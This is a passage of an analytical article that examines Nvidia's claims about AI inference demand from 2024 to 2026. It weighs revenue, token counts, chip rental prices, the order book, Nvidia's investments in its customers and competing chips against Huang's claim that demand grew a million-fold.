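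Nvidia repeated the estimate of "about 40%" in May 2024, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, and raised it to "more than 40%" in August, according to AllMind's *NVDA Q2 2025 Earnings Call*. Both figures covered the previous four quarters. Nvidia appears not to have given a percentage since. On the February 2025 call at which Kress gave the 100-times figure, Huang said the "vast majority of compute today is actually inference", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. He was describing the work done on machines of every age, whereas Kress had estimated a share of one year's revenue, so his remark doesn't update the 40% estimate. In May 2026 Kress credited an "inflection in inference demand" for part of a record quarter, according to NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), but neither executive gave a percentage.

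Estimates from outside Nvidia vary widely. The analyst Jack Gold expects inference to make up 80 to 85% of AI workloads, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia GTC*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion, or less than 30%, to inference. OpenAI does far more research than most companies that use Nvidia's chips, so its inference share should be below average. But developers like OpenAI are also among the heaviest users of those chips, which makes it harder to believe that inference was already the "vast majority" of computing in February 2025.

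### Why the share is hard to measure

Nvidia records the sale of a chip, but the buyer decides how to use it. A developer can train a model on chips and later use them to serve customers, so a chip bought for training in 2023 may run inference for years, and that work does not appear as a new sale. C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, asked about this reuse in February 2024. Huang called it "the really cool part" and said Nvidia's chips were programmable enough to run each new kind of model as it appeared.

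Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference harder to draw. When a model writes out a practice attempt, it uses the same kind of computing as when it answers a customer, but the purpose is to train the model. Fierce Sensors quoted Huang telling investors in February 2025 that post-training, the stage that includes this practice, used more computing than pretraining. An estimate of inference's share that counts practice tokens as inference could therefore be far higher than one that counts them as training. Kress and Huang didn't explain how they had counted them.

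In May 2026 Nvidia began dividing its data-center revenue by type of customer. "Hyperscale", which covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, brought in $38 billion in the quarter from February to April. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises brought in $37 billion. When Moore, who had asked in 2024 how Nvidia measured the inference share, asked why Nvidia had introduced the new categories, Huang replied, "We wanted you to understand our business better". Both categories combine training and inference. For example, an AI cloud might rent one building to a developer for training and another to a chatbot company, and Nvidia would count its sales for both buildings in the same category.

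### Growth in sales

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $39 billion in the quarter from February to April 2025, according to *How Nvidia's next-gen GPUs are fueling an inference supercycle* (Chen, 2025). NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 2.8 times as much. Annual growth rose from 73% in the earlier quarter to 110% in the later one. After the October results, management raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

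This growth is exceptional for a company of Nvidia's size, and it disproves the early-2025 fear that cheap models would soon shrink the market for chips. It is weaker evidence that reasoning models caused the increase in demand. Kress told investors in May 2026 that two things were driving construction of AI data centers. One was the adoption of AI products, which had moved from one-shot answers to reasoning and then to agents. The other was the continuing move of search, advertising and recommender systems from ordinary processors to chips like Nvidia's. She didn't say how much of the growth came from each.

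Part of the revenue comes from networking equipment, which connects the chips. In the quarter from February to April 2026, networking revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier to $15 billion, and revenue from computing systems rose 77% to $60 billion.

Each dollar buys more tokens than it used to, so use can grow faster than sales. Multiplying the 2.8 by the 35-fold saving that Nvidia claims for Blackwell Ultra over Hopper would overstate the growth in use, because customers had made much of that switch before the period began. Blackwell already supplied nearly 70% of data-center computing revenue in early 2025. Kress gave a more relevant figure when she said that Blackwell Ultra's throughput had risen 2.7 times in six months on a standard set of tests. If every system improved that much, spending 2.8 times as much would buy about 7.5 times as many tokens.

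Nvidia can also sell chips well before customers use them. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which had its first large Blackwell system running in October 2024. OpenAI did not release a model trained even partly on such systems until December 2025. Inference can start sooner because it doesn't require a new model, but a chip may still sit unused for months after it is sold because a building, power or software isn't ready.

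### Token counts and rental prices

Token counts measure use more directly. Huang said in May 2025 that the number of tokens generated by AI inference had "surged tenfold in just one year" (NVIDIA, 2025). That spring, Microsoft reported processing more than 100 trillion tokens in the first three months of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier.

Google's count grew much faster. The company said it processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion in April 2025 and more than 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. That is about a 134-fold rise in 18 months, so total use has grown 100-fold at one very large company. But Google's figure includes text that its models read, and covers products such as the AI summaries above search results, which people see without requesting them. It doesn't measure how much of the increase came from longer reasoning. Google also runs most of its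 AI on chips it designed itself, so little of this growth would appear in Nvidia's sales.

Rental prices are evidence of a shortage. Kress said in May 2026 that the price of renting an H100, Nvidia's main Hopper chip, had risen 20% since the start of the year, and that of its predecessor, the A100, nearly 15%. The A100 was about six years old, and chips normally lose value quickly. Lockwood cites an analysis in which a chip's computing time loses 70 to 80% of its value in two years. Since Blackwell produces tokens far more cheaply than either chip, customers would have little reason to pay more for H100s and A100s if they could get enough Blackwell chips.

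Kress chose the starting date, though, and gave no dollar prices, so her percentages don't show how far rents had fallen before January. Rising rents also show only that demand was growing faster than supply, not whether that demand came from reasoning models, training or recommender systems.

### The "1 million times" claim

In the March 2026 keynote, Huang said the computing needed for a piece of AI work had increased "by roughly 10,000 times" in two years, and that use had "probably gone up by 100 times" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). He multiplied the two to claim that demand had increased by 1 million times, his largest claim about growth. He traced the increase per task through ChatGPT, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but he cited no measurements for either factor.

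A 10,000-fold increase is possible for some tasks. If a chatbot's answer in early 2024 took 500 tokens, a programming agent that works for hours and keeps rereading its files could process 10,000 times as many, or 5 million. An increase that large isn't typical even of agents, which used only 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request in the OpenRouter data.

The 100-fold increase in use is also hard to confirm. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold, from about 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. Each person may also have used it more often, and other services grew, so a 100-fold increase is conceivable.

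The bigger problem is that multiplying the two factors assumes the average task came to need 10,000 times as much computing. If only one task in a hundred did, and the other 99 stayed the same, the average task would need about 101 times as much. With 100 times as many tasks, total computing would rise about 10,000-fold, a hundredth of what Huang claimed.

Nvidia's sales allow a rough comparison over the same two years. Data-center revenue was $18.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Two years later it was about $62 billion, or 3.4 times as much, calculated from the figures Kress gave in May 2026. The table also includes the falling cost of tokens and uses the most generous possible assumption, that inference's share of sales rose from 40% to 100%.

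| What the estimate includes | Increase over two years |
|---|---|
| Data-center revenue alone | 3.4 times |
| Revenue, with tokens 10 times cheaper | 34 times |
| Revenue, with tokens 35 times cheaper | about 120 times |
| The same, with inference's share rising from 40% to 100% | about 300 times |
| Huang's claim | 1,000,000 times |

The comparison is crude because older chips stay in use, so the number of machines running doesn't rise in proportion to one quarter's sales, and because companies can also use rivals' chips. But these corrections would have to raise the estimate more than 3,000-fold to reach Huang's figure. The figure also doesn't fit his earlier statement. If the number of tokens generated rose tenfold in the year to May 2025, it would have had to rise about 100,000-fold in the rest of the two-year period.

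Huang was talking about demand, however, and sales measure only the demand that Nvidia could meet. He told the keynote audience that Nvidia was "going to be short", and in May he said he expected Rubin to be in short supply for as long as Nvidia sold it. A company that sells everything it can make reports the same revenue whether its customers wanted twice as much or a thousand times as much, so Nvidia's sales can't disprove a claim about unmet demand.

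The order book comes closer to measuring that part. Huang said in the keynote that a year earlier he had seen about $500 billion of very firm demand for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026, and that he now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027. The total had roughly doubled, but the later figure covers an additional year.

Demand also depends on price. Almost anyone would take a thousand times more computing if it were free, so a figure for unmet demand means little without the price buyers would pay. If customers had wanted thousands of times more computing than they could get at 2026 prices, they would probably have bid rental prices up by far more than 20%. Long contracts can hold prices down for a while, but not in a shortage that large.

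Huang called the million figure "the feeling that we all have". He said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic felt that their revenue would rise if they could get more capacity. The order book and the rents support the more modest claim that developers wanted more chips than they could get.

### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Skeptics also point out that Nvidia supplies some of the money its customers spend. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Two months later it said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed at the same time to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud computing that runs on Nvidia's machines. Some of the sales that result from such investments may reflect Nvidia's confidence more than its customers' need.

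These sums are too small to explain most of the growth. Nvidia's data-center business took in more in the quarter to October 2026 than the entire proposed OpenAI investment, which was to be spread over years. An investment in a developer also can't produce users for its models. The effect on growth could still be larger than the sums invested, because a company with Nvidia's backing can borrow more from others.

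Chip rents also affect that borrowing. Kress said the market for renting Nvidia's chips was "a critical foundation" on which the industry was financing billions in construction. Lenders are more willing to fund a data center when they expect its chips to hold their value. High rents therefore help finance more chip purchases, and a fall in rents could reduce Nvidia's sales even if token use did not fall.

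Customers' expectations of income are another weak point. Huang's 2026 keynote included a chart of the revenue that a gigawatt of chips could earn in a year, which Lockwood reports as about $30 billion for Blackwell and $150 billion for Rubin. Lockwood objects that these figures assume every chip is busy all year and leave out the cost of the data center, roughly $10 billion for a gigawatt of Blackwell by Lockwood's estimate. Lockwood accepts that Rubin is better value than Blackwell, but writes "Absolutely not" about the chance that anyone will make $150 billion a year from Rubin. Huang told investors in May 2026 that "tokens are now profitable", but he gave no customer's accounts to support this.

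### Competition for inference

Even if demand for inference grows as fast as Huang believes, customers could meet it with other companies' chips. In May 2026, Muse told Huang that investors were "keenly focused" on Nvidia's share of the inference market and asked how Rubin would affect it.

Huang replied that the share was growing "very, very quickly", but he didn't give a figure. He said more companies were building leading models than before, and he expected all of them to adopt Rubin from the start. Nvidia had also gained Anthropic as a customer; until recently it had supplied "largely zero" of Anthropic's computing. He said Nvidia had "the vast majority" of inference among smaller clouds, enterprises and governments, because those customers want complete systems and don't design chips.

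Anthropic had built some of the world's best models largely on chips from Google and Amazon, and Lockwood thinks it turned to Nvidia because those two companies couldn't add capacity fast enough. At the time of the March 2026 conference, none of the three top-ranked models depended exclusively on Nvidia's technology, and only four of the top ten did. Lockwood suspects that Nvidia talks so much about inference because it no longer leads in training.

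The Anthropic case supports Huang's account of demand, since a developer that had used up its other suppliers' capacity still needed more. It gives less reason to expect Nvidia to keep its share, because a customer that came for spare capacity could leave once its original suppliers have enough. Revenue from hyperscale customers, some of which design their own chips, grew 12% between the last quarter of fiscal 2026 and the first of fiscal 2027, while revenue from smaller clouds and enterprises grew 31%. The difference is consistent with the largest customers moving inference work to their own chips, but one quarter is too short to show this, and Huang said Nvidia was gaining share among those customers.

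Other rivals make chips only for inference. One of them, Groq, announced in December 2025 that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia, and in March 2026 Nvidia introduced a system based on it. Nvidia had announced its own inference chip, Rubin CPX, in September 2025 with three launch customers, but Huang didn't mention it in the March keynote, and Lockwood concludes that Nvidia had dropped it. The Groq system gives each user very fast replies but has low throughput and can't process much text at once. Huang told investors in May that such chips would remain a niche product for some time. He put their current market share at "a lot less than 20%", though he thought the premium tokens they produce could someday reach 20%.
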